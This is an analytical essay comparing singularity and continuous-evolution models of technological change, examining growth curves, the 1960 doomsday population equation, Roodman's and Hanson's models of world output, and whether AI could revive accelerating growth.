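# Sudden Singularity or Continuous Evolution: Two Models of Future Technological Change

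## What do the two models claim?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which technology changes too fast or too strangely for earlier patterns to hold. Most people who expect a singularity think machines will cause it. They argue that once computers can improve computers, each generation will build a better successor, and technology will change faster than it did when humans set the pace. The philosopher David Thorstad defines the result as a fundamental discontinuity in human history.

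In the older model, continuous evolution, technology changes because people try variants, keep the ones that work and build new things out of existing ones, while competition determines which technologies spread. Its proponents expect the same processes to continue even if computers take over the inventing from people, though change might become very fast.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology has changed in the past and how far anyone can extend that pattern into the future. Knowing how AI works is therefore not enough to resolve their disagreement.

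### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology with von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. Technology seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir, and Ulam gave no date or mechanism and did not mention thinking machines. The worry about acceleration was older. Fisher and Severini point out that in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams drew a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output, and that he later expected progress to resemble a vertical line by 2025 at the latest.

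The British mathematician Irving John Good supplied the missing mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later writers date to 1965, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". In the abstract, he bet that the first such machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess on what principles later ones would work, since machines would be designing them.

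Good thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century, but it did not. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and added that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and improved human biology. The first three depended on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades.

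Vinge used an analogy to argue that change would be fast. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection, which tests variants by letting them live or die. Humans can test ideas in their heads, and Vinge estimated that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection would. He argued that a mind able to run such tests much faster still would open a gap like the one between humans and other animals. He also argued that nobody could stop this, because every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage, and a ban would only give that advantage to someone else.

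The analogy is suggestive, but it supports less than Vinge took it to. It gives a reason to expect faster problem-solving, but little indication of how much faster the rest of the world would then move. Vinge also contrasted the singularity with an odd alternative. If it failed to come, he expected hardware progress to level off because people would be unable to automate ever more complex design work, and the result would be a golden age and "an end of progress". He hardly discusses steady progress without a singularity, which the rival view predicts, in the essay.

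### The case for continuity

Four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler asked for a theory of evolution for machines. In the obvious candidate, modelled on Darwin's theory, many designers produce many versions of a device, buyers and engineers favour the better ones, and later designs inherit the improvements. The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, accepts this account for technologies that already exist, such as helicopters and mobile phones. He rejects it for the origin of new kinds of technology, because no accumulation of small changes to a piston engine yields a jet engine.

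Arthur's own explanation is that new technologies are combinations of existing ones. A satellite navigation system, for example, combines satellites, computing chips, radio receivers and atomic clocks, all of which existed before it. Even when inventors harness a new physical effect, they use existing equipment. Radar relies on metal reflecting radio waves, but inventors needed transmitters and receivers to exploit this effect. Each new technology can then become a component of others.

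Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tested this on a computer. They wrote a program that started with one simple logic circuit and wired copies together at random. Whenever a combination met a need on a list they had drawn up, it became a building block for further combinations. After about a quarter of a million steps, the program had built an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When they removed the simpler needs from the list, neither the intermediate circuits nor the complex ones appeared.

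This is a good argument that even a very capable inventor would have to pass through intermediate steps, but it doesn't establish how long those steps would take. Polak and Arthur's program combined parts blindly, and a designer who could foresee the failures would avoid most of them. Arthur also grants that technology builds itself only through human agency, as a coral reef grows only through the work of small organisms. If machines took over that work, his account of what technologies are made of would still hold, but technology could develop at any pace.

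Other defenders of continuity focus on the world that inventions have to fit into. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited comments on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, then opened a two-week debate on an email list. In *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), the philosopher Max More allowed that superintelligence might appear abruptly but expected its effects on the world to be continuous, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. Damien Sullivan went further in a post collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). He observed that companies already make things that no single person fully understands, such as the Boeing 747. Posthuman minds linked directly together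 might organise more efficiently, he argued, but they would use the same type of process as today's markets and firms.

Both men assumed that humans would do most of the slow work. More recognized this weakness and made an exception for cases where advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrive before superintelligence.

### Four growth curves

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of a curve, and the terms for these shapes have exact meanings. *Linear* growth adds the same amount in each period. *Exponential* growth adds the same percentage, so each doubling takes the same time. In *super-exponential* growth, the percentage keeps rising, and the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. *Hyperbolic* growth is super-exponential growth that follows a constant multiple of 1/(t* − t) and reaches infinity at a definite date, t*.

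Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a formula that contains three of the four:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge (or output, or capability), X′ is the speed at which it grows, and g is a constant. The exponent φ determines how strongly the existing stock contributes to further growth. Growth is linear when φ = 0, exponential when φ = 1, and hyperbolic when φ = 2. For any φ above 1, X becomes infinite in finite time.

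Every curve in the table starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year (g = 0.1). In the super-exponential column, the growth rate rises by one percentage point each year. Such growth eventually exceeds any exponential but never becomes infinite.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
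| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 3.06 | 5.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 4.39 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 4.48 | infinite |
| 20 | 3.00 | 7.39 | 54.6 | no value |

In year 2 the four curves are within about 4% of one another, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 9.9 the hyperbolic curve is 37 times as high as the exponential. The hyperbolic curve takes five years to double, then two and a half years to double again, then a year and a quarter. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, the curve doubles infinitely many times before year 10.

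Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and finds few people, if any, who believe in literally infinite progress. Some critics dismiss the singularity because nothing real becomes infinite, but they are rejecting a claim that few, if any, of its proponents make. A growth model with a mathematical singularity must stop being true by the date of that singularity, because some limit that the model leaves out will have taken hold. The model may still fit well until shortly before then.

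### Three meanings of "sudden"

People call a change sudden for different reasons, and evidence for one kind of suddenness is often no evidence for another.

Something can jump in *level* without growing any faster afterwards. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, rises by half in a single year, and then goes back to growing by 3%. That one year contains roughly 14 years of ordinary progress. In his comment on Vinge, Hanson suspected that faster thinking would cause this kind of jump. If calculations become cheaper once, the world economy gets a one-time boost, but we can't infer from this how fast it will grow from then on.

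The *growth rate* can rise instead. If growth goes from 3% to 30% a year, output doesn't jump on the day of the change, and an economist might not notice a month later. But output then doubles in under three years rather than 23.

The *process* can also change, meaning how new variants arise and how some of them win out. Vinge's contrast between natural selection and thought is a claim of this kind, and his singularity turned out to be one too. When pressed in the 1998 debate, Vinge reduced his position to two points, which Finney and colleagues reprint: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress that are qualitatively harder to understand. He no longer included speed in the claim, and listed a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff" as two ways the same event might happen. Hanson complained, with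 some justification, that this left him with little to test, but the retreat also showed that Vinge's original idea had combined separate claims about speed and process.

The models make one claim about whether the curve of technological change is smooth or abrupt, and another about whether the process behind it is old or new. Either kind of curve could occur with either kind of process.

| | Old process | New process |
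|---|---|---|
| **Smooth curve** | More's "Surge" | The "Metaman" scenario |
| **Abrupt curve** | Hanson's next growth mode | Vinge's hard takeoff |

More and Vinge sit in opposite corners, and most popular accounts of the dispute stop with them. The other two cells are less familiar.

An unchanged law can produce an abrupt curve. The hyperbolic column above follows one rule from year 0 to year 9.9, yet somebody living through the last few months would feel that the world had broken with its past. Hanson's forecast is roughly another example. In an essay quoted by Econlib (2008), he estimated that if the next great economic transition resembled the past two, growth would speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold. Dividing the world economy's current doubling time of about 15 years by those figures gives a doubling every three weeks to three months, though Hanson himself gives a week to a month.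 He expected a new technology, copies of human brains running on computers, to set this off through an old mechanism, in which an economy explores more innovations as it grows larger.

A new process can start slowly. "Metaman" is the idea that humanity and its machines are growing together into a single global organism. Vinge thought its takeoff would probably be very "gentle", and remembered a man in a conference audience in 1982 who said that it had happened centuries ago. Theories of how separate units merge into larger ones also suggest that a slow start is likely. Sandberg describes the new layer of control in such mergers as rudimentary at first, doing little beyond coordinating the parts, which specialise only later. The output figures might show nothing unusual for a long time.

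A more abrupt change would give people less warning. On Hanson's figures, if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, allowing for the faster pace, the world economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal. Two years after that, it might have grown a million-fold. Vinge expected less warning still, and thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

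A new process creates a different problem, because it makes the past a less reliable guide. Even a long, steady trend offers little reassurance, since it reflects what the old process did. But if competition and selection still operate, economics and evolutionary theory still apply, however fast events move. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also commented in 1998, thought rival superintelligences would be partly predictable for that reason, though he suspected there might be no rivals.

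## Does the long record of growth point to a singularity?

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a hyperbolic curve to almost two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on the date in the title. That date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. But the curve was more accurate than professional forecasts for about twenty years, and economists later found a plausible reason why growth had accelerated in this way. Some people expect AI to make that reason apply again.

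### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that humans differ because they communicate. People can form coalitions, and the authors treated a well-connected population as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would play that game better, so the growth rate would rise with the number of people, N:

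dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants that the data have to supply. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that k = 0.990 fitted best. That is very close to 1, which is the case φ = 2 in Sandberg's formula, the hyperbolic one. Rounding k to 1 gives a simple rule:

N = 1.8 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)

The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the fitted curve. The end date was uncertain by five and a half years either way. Von Foerster chose 13 November because it was a Friday and his birthday, and the paper was partly a joke. It also ran the equation backwards, which put the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

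On this curve, each doubling takes half of the time that remains.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26 | 7.9 | 15% |

The formula's population forecasts were too low for the first few decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that the economist Javier Birchenall, in a *Science* essay this October, found that the formula consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993.

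The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, when the formula required only 1.6 or 1.7%. Population therefore moved ahead of the formula's curve and stayed ahead until the 1990s. Anyone who judged the theory by total population would still have thought it sound in 1990, a generation after the growth rate had stopped rising. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

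Demographers attacked the paper from the start. One objection, which The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts, was that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This is true, but the formula doesn't require such a fast doubling until 18 months before the end, when it predicts 120 billion people on Earth. The objection rules out only an infinite population, and doesn't help determine when the trend would fail.

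### More people, more ideas

The paper was vague about how a bigger coalition makes life better. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a more definite mechanism. Many people can use an idea at once without using it up. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large will make twice as many inventions, and everyone in it can benefit from them all.

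Kremer combined this with an observation by Thomas Malthus. Before the industrial era, better farming didn't make most people richer for long, because more of their children survived and the population grew until there was only just enough food again. Population therefore kept pace with technology. Since a larger population also improved technology faster, the growth rate of population should be proportional to its size, which is the doomsday equation with k = 1.

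Kremer tested this against population estimates going back a million years and found that growth sped up roughly in line with population until the mid-twentieth century. This was mostly von Foerster's pattern again, over a longer period. Geography provided a more independent test. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them after about 1500. As predicted, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out.

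The test is clever, but it has five data points, and the regions also differed in climate and in the crops and animals that people could domesticate. It supports the direction of the effect but can't establish that doubling the population doubles the growth rate, and the date of a singularity depends on the size of the effect.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

Population is an awkward measure of progress once people use their gains to live better instead of having more children. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. David Roodman wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know whether history offered any guidance about a future economic explosion.

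His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first figure is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard guess at bare subsistence. The output figures before about 1800 mostly reflect population, so the series gives less independent support to the population curve than its length suggests.

In the smooth version of Roodman's curve, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power of about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. This feedback is weaker than in von Foerster's equation, where each doubling of population doubles the growth rate, but it is still strong enough to send output to infinity in 2047.

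Real history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks whose effects carry forward. He then ran 10,000 simulated histories. In some, economic take-off came thousands of years early or late, but actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles. When he started the simulations from 2019, the median date of the explosion was again 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it would never happen was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

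No historical data could justify that much confidence. The figure is valid only if the equation is right, as Roodman acknowledges, and he also found evidence that it isn't. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700, simulated forward to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated the test for later dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were correct, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, but the last four, all since 1990, were low. By my arithmetic, the smooth curve implies growth of about 6.4% for 2019, whereas output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year.

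The model underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates it in the recent past. Hanson reads the same record as a series of separate growth modes. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, doubts that the early data are good enough to support a single accelerating curve.

### What an infinity in a model means

Roodman didn't dismiss the infinity, because it follows from fairly ordinary economics. In economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, and growth settles to a steady pace. Roodman changed the model to let the economy invest in technology as well.

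He illustrated the result with an economy that has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so it adds 4 units to each input, bringing each to 6 and output to 36. Another generation brings output to 1,764, so output has grown by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

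This economy never becomes infinite, however many generations pass. The smooth equation reaches infinity only because it treats innovation as infinitely many tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to spread, and that delay prevents infinite growth while still allowing enormous growth.

Roodman also thinks the infinity means that the model leaves something out. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output exploded and then collapsed as the resources ran out. He therefore takes the record as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could surge or crash. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge.

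This is a sensible way to read the model, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2047. It also has to fit a century of fairly steady growth per person in the industrial countries, which is why economists liked Solow's model in the first place.

### A bend around 1700

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko returned to population with newer data and plotted 1/N instead of N, where N is the population. If growth is hyperbolic, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. Earlier researchers had often drawn graphs that required them to pick the date first. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, for example, tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000, and Yakovenko notes that all three gave decent fits. That method therefore couldn't determine the date to within twenty years, even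 with data for the whole twentieth century.

Yakovenko found that a single hyperbola doesn't fit the whole population record. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. (This doubling time corresponds to the growth time of 2,800 years in the paper's text. The abstract gives 2,080, but only 2,800 agrees with the paper's other figures.) Growth then accelerated gently, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1693, growth switched to a much steeper curve with a singularity in 2030. The number of people added each year roughly quadrupled at the switch, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

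This undermines the claim by von Foerster and his co-authors in the 1960 paper that Elizabeth I could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, somebody in 1690 with good population data would have predicted a date eleven centuries too late. The 1960 formula also gives only 89 million people for the year 1, less than half of the 190 million on Yakovenko's curve. Extrapolation can also overestimate growth. Birchenall calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from Neolithic growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

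The predicted date of the singularity therefore depends heavily on when somebody fits the curve. Roodman's poor results for the nineteenth century point to a similar break. He used output, which by then had begun to diverge from population.

After 2000 the data left Yakovenko's second curve as well. He borrowed a formula from physics that follows the hyperbola closely at first but turns before it reaches infinity:

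N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here C is a constant. This gives a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

That forecast already looks wrong. The world has about 8.3 billion people and is still growing, though the comparison is inexact because Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The United Nations' current projection (2024) is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then 10.2 billion in 2100. Even in the UN's low-birth scenario, described in Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), population rises until 2053 and reaches 8.9 billion. Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) projected a higher peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076, using a model fitted to the period in which growth has slowed as population has risen.

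Yakovenko's formula is questionable because it makes the decline in population a mirror image of the rise. To reach 5.82 billion by 2062, world population would have to shrink by an average of about 1.1% a year, faster than the 0.77% that Nautilus gives as Japan's current rate of decline. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two late. He may well be right that it will come earlier than the UN expects, but the formula's fit to past growth is little evidence of how fast population will fall.

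### Why the trend broke

In Kremer's loop, better technology produced more food, more food meant more surviving children, and some of those children grew up to improve technology again. The loop broke when prosperity stopped leading to more children.

Women had four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 today, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Population is still rising mainly because large generations born earlier are now having children. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the usual explanations for smaller families: family planning, women's education, contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which means parents no longer need extra births in case some children die.

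Von Foerster and his co-authors had called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. Average family size has since fallen to about that level without one. Demographers were slow to see how far it would fall, and the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

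The blogger Scott Alexander extended the explanation to the economy in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). For thousands of years, the time the world economy took to double had been shrinking, and it seemed set to reach zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 it stopped shrinking. Alexander argued that economic acceleration had depended on an accelerating supply of inventors, and that industrial machines such as tractors could replace farmhands but not inventors.

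The timing is a problem for this account. World population growth was only just peaking in the 1960s, and babies take at least twenty years to become inventors, so a shortage of births after 1960 can't have slowed innovation in 1960. Alexander's partial answer is that most inventions came from rich countries, where population had levelled off sooner. The break in his graph also looks sharper than it is, because he counted years back from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the most recent decades. If the count starts from 2100 instead, a straight line passes much closer to the latest points.

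I still find the basic explanation persuasive. Rich societies spent their extra income on comfort and education, and only a small part of it on additional researchers. The share of their people working in research grew, but it can't grow forever.

### Could AI restore the loop?

Alexander, drawing on conversations with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argued that AI could supply the missing link between wealth and the number of inventors. A richer economy can buy more computers and run more AI systems that do research, and their discoveries make the economy richer still. The number of researchers can then grow without people having more children. The AI systems also need not be much cleverer than people, because growth in Kremer's mechanism depends on the number of inventors.

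The new loop might also run much faster than the old one. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than two decades, while copying a trained AI model onto more computers takes very little time. If so, the historical growth curves would be a poor guide to speed, because they describe a process limited by the length of human childhood and by slow communication.

The argument assumes that AI can take over nearly all of the work of research. If every project still needed a week of a human expert's time, the supply of experts would limit the number of projects, no matter how many AI systems were available. The argument also assumes that more money can keep buying more AI research, which means that chip factories, power stations and laboratories have to expand along with the software.

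The outcome also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers already have to spend more and more to keep improving chips at the same pace. Roodman found that growth in his model economies could still explode because the money available for research also grew, but this depends on whether that money grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists who model AI-driven growth disagree about which would grow faster, and about how much the parts of the economy that AI can't speed up would hold back the rest.

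Finally, somebody has to keep reinvesting the gains in research. The population loop broke even as food became more plentiful, because parents who could support more children chose to have fewer. The owners of AI systems could also spend their gains on other things, though a company or country that did so might fall behind its rivals.

The long record gives the argument some support because it suggests that a feedback loop between inventors and inventions can drive acceleration for thousands of years, even when the inventors are few and poorly connected. A future explosion would depend on whether AI meets the conditions above, and a curve fitted to past population or output cannot show whether it will.

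## Is history one accelerating process or a series of growth modes?

A feedback loop between people and ideas should make growth speed up continuously, if only slightly. But the long record also fits a history in which the growth rate stayed roughly steady for thousands of years and then rose twice, with farming and with industry. If so, von Foerster and Roodman extrapolated a continuous acceleration that didn't happen, and another speed-up would require another new way of producing things.

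### Hanson's exponential modes

Robin Hanson turned this view into a formula in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He started from the world output series of economic historian DeLong (1998), who had combined Kremer's population figures with estimates of income per person. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones based on genetics, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

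He assumed that each broad way of making a living, or growth mode, grows at its own constant rate. Call the output of the old mode x and that of the new one y. The simplest model adds them. Because y grows faster, it is negligible for a long time and then takes over. Simple addition also fixes how abrupt the takeover is, though, and Hanson wanted the data to decide that. He therefore used a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

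Output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is ordinary addition. When a is very large, output is whichever of x and y is larger, so the economy switches when the new mode overtakes the old. When a is close to 0, the two growth rates blend over a very long time. Hanson took a value above 1 to mean that the modes compete for the same resources, and a value below 1 to mean that each makes the other more productive.

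His preferred fit has three economic modes. He listed the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in output due to the mode | Value of a on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150-fold | 480-fold | – |
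| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250-fold | 190-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | over 590-fold | 0.094 |

These figures come from the May 2000 version. Hanson revised the paper that December, keeping the three modes and summarizing them in round numbers. In his summary, each mode multiplied output a few hundred times and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

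Farming came in sharply and industry gradually, relative to how fast each economy grew. By Hanson's estimates, farming's weight in the overall growth rate rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, and the same change for industry takes about 430. That is less than three doubling times for the farming economy but nearly 70 for the industrial one. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that hunters and farmers needed the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry and industry sent better tools back to the farms. This is plausible, though he came up with it after seeing the numbers.

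Hanson's model dates the transition to industry at 2020, which looks strange because it means that the world was only halfway through the transition that year and that growth should keep rising towards 12% a year. The formula implies that world output grew 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it actually doubled. Part of the gap may come from the data, because DeLong's preferred series counts the growing variety of goods as extra growth and ordinary output figures don't. Even so, the model seems to have overestimated recent growth, as Roodman's did.

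Hanson's preferred three-mode formula fitted the earlier record much better than a single hyperbola. Its average error was 1.7%, or 1.8% if he simply added four modes, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But his formula has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so it ought to fit better. A fairer test is to use only figures up to 1900 to predict growth in the twentieth century, when output grew 37-fold. The four added modes predicted 35-fold growth. The three-mode formula predicted only 22-fold because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late.

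### A forecast from three speed-ups

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble an earlier one. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by each of the speed-ups in the table gives possible new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He sketched a transition that people first notice in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

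The timing was much less certain. If industry produced only as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings another way gave 2067 or 2075, and a comparison with brain growth gave 2120.

The doubling time looks precise mainly because the three speed-ups are similar in this version of the model. When Hanson added four modes instead, the same method gave anything from 18 days to four years. He first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), with a range of one month to four years. By December 2000 he wrote of "days, not years", but he had also become more cautious about whether it would happen. In May he had written that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, and in the later text, which Holden Karnofsky quotes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*,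 this became "could see".

Three speed-ups are a very small sample. Even if Hanson was right that each is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, the chance that the next one falls between the smallest and largest so far would be one half. It drops to one third if we leave out the step from brains to hunting, which is hardly an economic transition. The calculation also assumes that there will be a next mode.

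The formula also doesn't explain why a new mode appears. Roodman pointed out that, taken literally, it implies that industry was already growing two million years ago and took a long time to become visible. Hanson suggested that a new mode might become possible only once the economy is large or dense enough, which makes more sense, but the equation he fitted doesn't include that threshold.

### Garfinkel's case against the smooth curve

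In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) asked whether the early data could support a hyperbola at all. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Other series are no more reliable. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six candidate datasets and finds that all of them rely on broadly the same method, "educated guess-work". In *WEEK 2*, the notes for a graduate course, DeLong (2026) describes his long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Hanson's error of 1.7% is less impressive in this light, because it measures how well his curve fits the estimates, and the estimates themselves must be off by much more than that.

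Garfinkel then took the estimates at face value and fitted an equation to them:

Growth rate of population = c × P^b

Here P is population and c is a constant. Growth is exponential if b = 0, and population reaches infinity in finite time if b is above 0. Kremer's theory puts b at 1. Garfinkel started with data from 10,000 BCE and added one data point at a time. He couldn't distinguish b from 0 until the data reached about 1750. With the data up to 1700, the plausible range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, b came out above 0, but mostly because of one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming was beginning.

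Adding the years after 1750 makes b clearly positive, but this does little to distinguish one accelerating process from a series of growth modes, because an economy that didn't grow at all before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2% would also produce a positive b.

Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon evidence. Archaeologists can estimate how a region's population changed by counting how much charcoal, bone and other remains date from each period. Most of the graphs he looked at show a short, steep rise, which researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming in that region, and in many of them population then stayed flat or fell. During those rises, population grew about as fast as it did between the years 1 and 1500 on the usual estimates, so the growth rate seems to have jumped rather than risen gradually, with little sign of acceleration between the two periods. But Garfinkel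 worked from published graphs and ran no statistical tests on them, and he gave about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon counts provide almost no evidence on this question.

### Christiano's and Roodman's replies

Paul Christiano accepted the point about bad data. The case for continuous acceleration had relied on a calculation about population. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and had grown at that pace for the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied 13,000 times before the year 1, far more than anyone thinks it did. So growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the earlier increase would be about a hundredfold, which is quite possible. Nobody knows the population in the year 1 well enough to choose between these estimates.

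But Christiano didn't think this made steps more likely. A model with three exponentials has about twice as many adjustable numbers as one with continuous but noisy acceleration, so he thought it needed much better evidence. He had fitted separate exponentials to simulated histories in which growth accelerated continuously with random shocks, and the fits looked good even though those histories contained no steps. He added that three clean exponentials fit worst after 1500, where the data are best. Garfinkel replied that he wouldn't expect a transition that reached different countries at different times to look clean, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had boosted population in the same period.

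Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b was 1, when any value above 0 leads to a singularity. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimated b for world output at 0.55, with a standard error of only 0.05. Garfinkel agreed that he had confused the two questions. But Roodman's estimate uses data up to 2019, which includes the industrial speed-up that the two sides are trying to explain, so it can't show that growth was already accelerating before then.

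Roodman also questioned what it means for a curve to fit, since any curve can be said to fit the population data if the gaps are dismissed as noise. A proper test checks whether the gaps look random, because a curve that stays below the data for a century is missing something. Kremer ran such checks, but Hanson and Garfinkel didn't. Roodman's own model doesn't pass comfortably because of its recent run of overestimates. He acknowledged this and said he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

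Christiano's suggestion makes the two pictures easier to reconcile. A small group growing much faster than everyone else hardly affects total growth while it produces a thousandth of the world's output, but it can dominate the growth rate by the time it produces a tenth. In his example, an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. When it reaches 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to overall growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. The economy seems to enter a new growth mode, although nothing has changed inside the fast-growing part. Hanson interpreted his modes in much the same way.

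The economic historian Anton Howes said in the same discussion that a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 might have had a negligible effect on total output, because most of the economy was agriculture. World output is therefore a poor way to date an invention, or even a wave of inventions.

### Two slow revolutions

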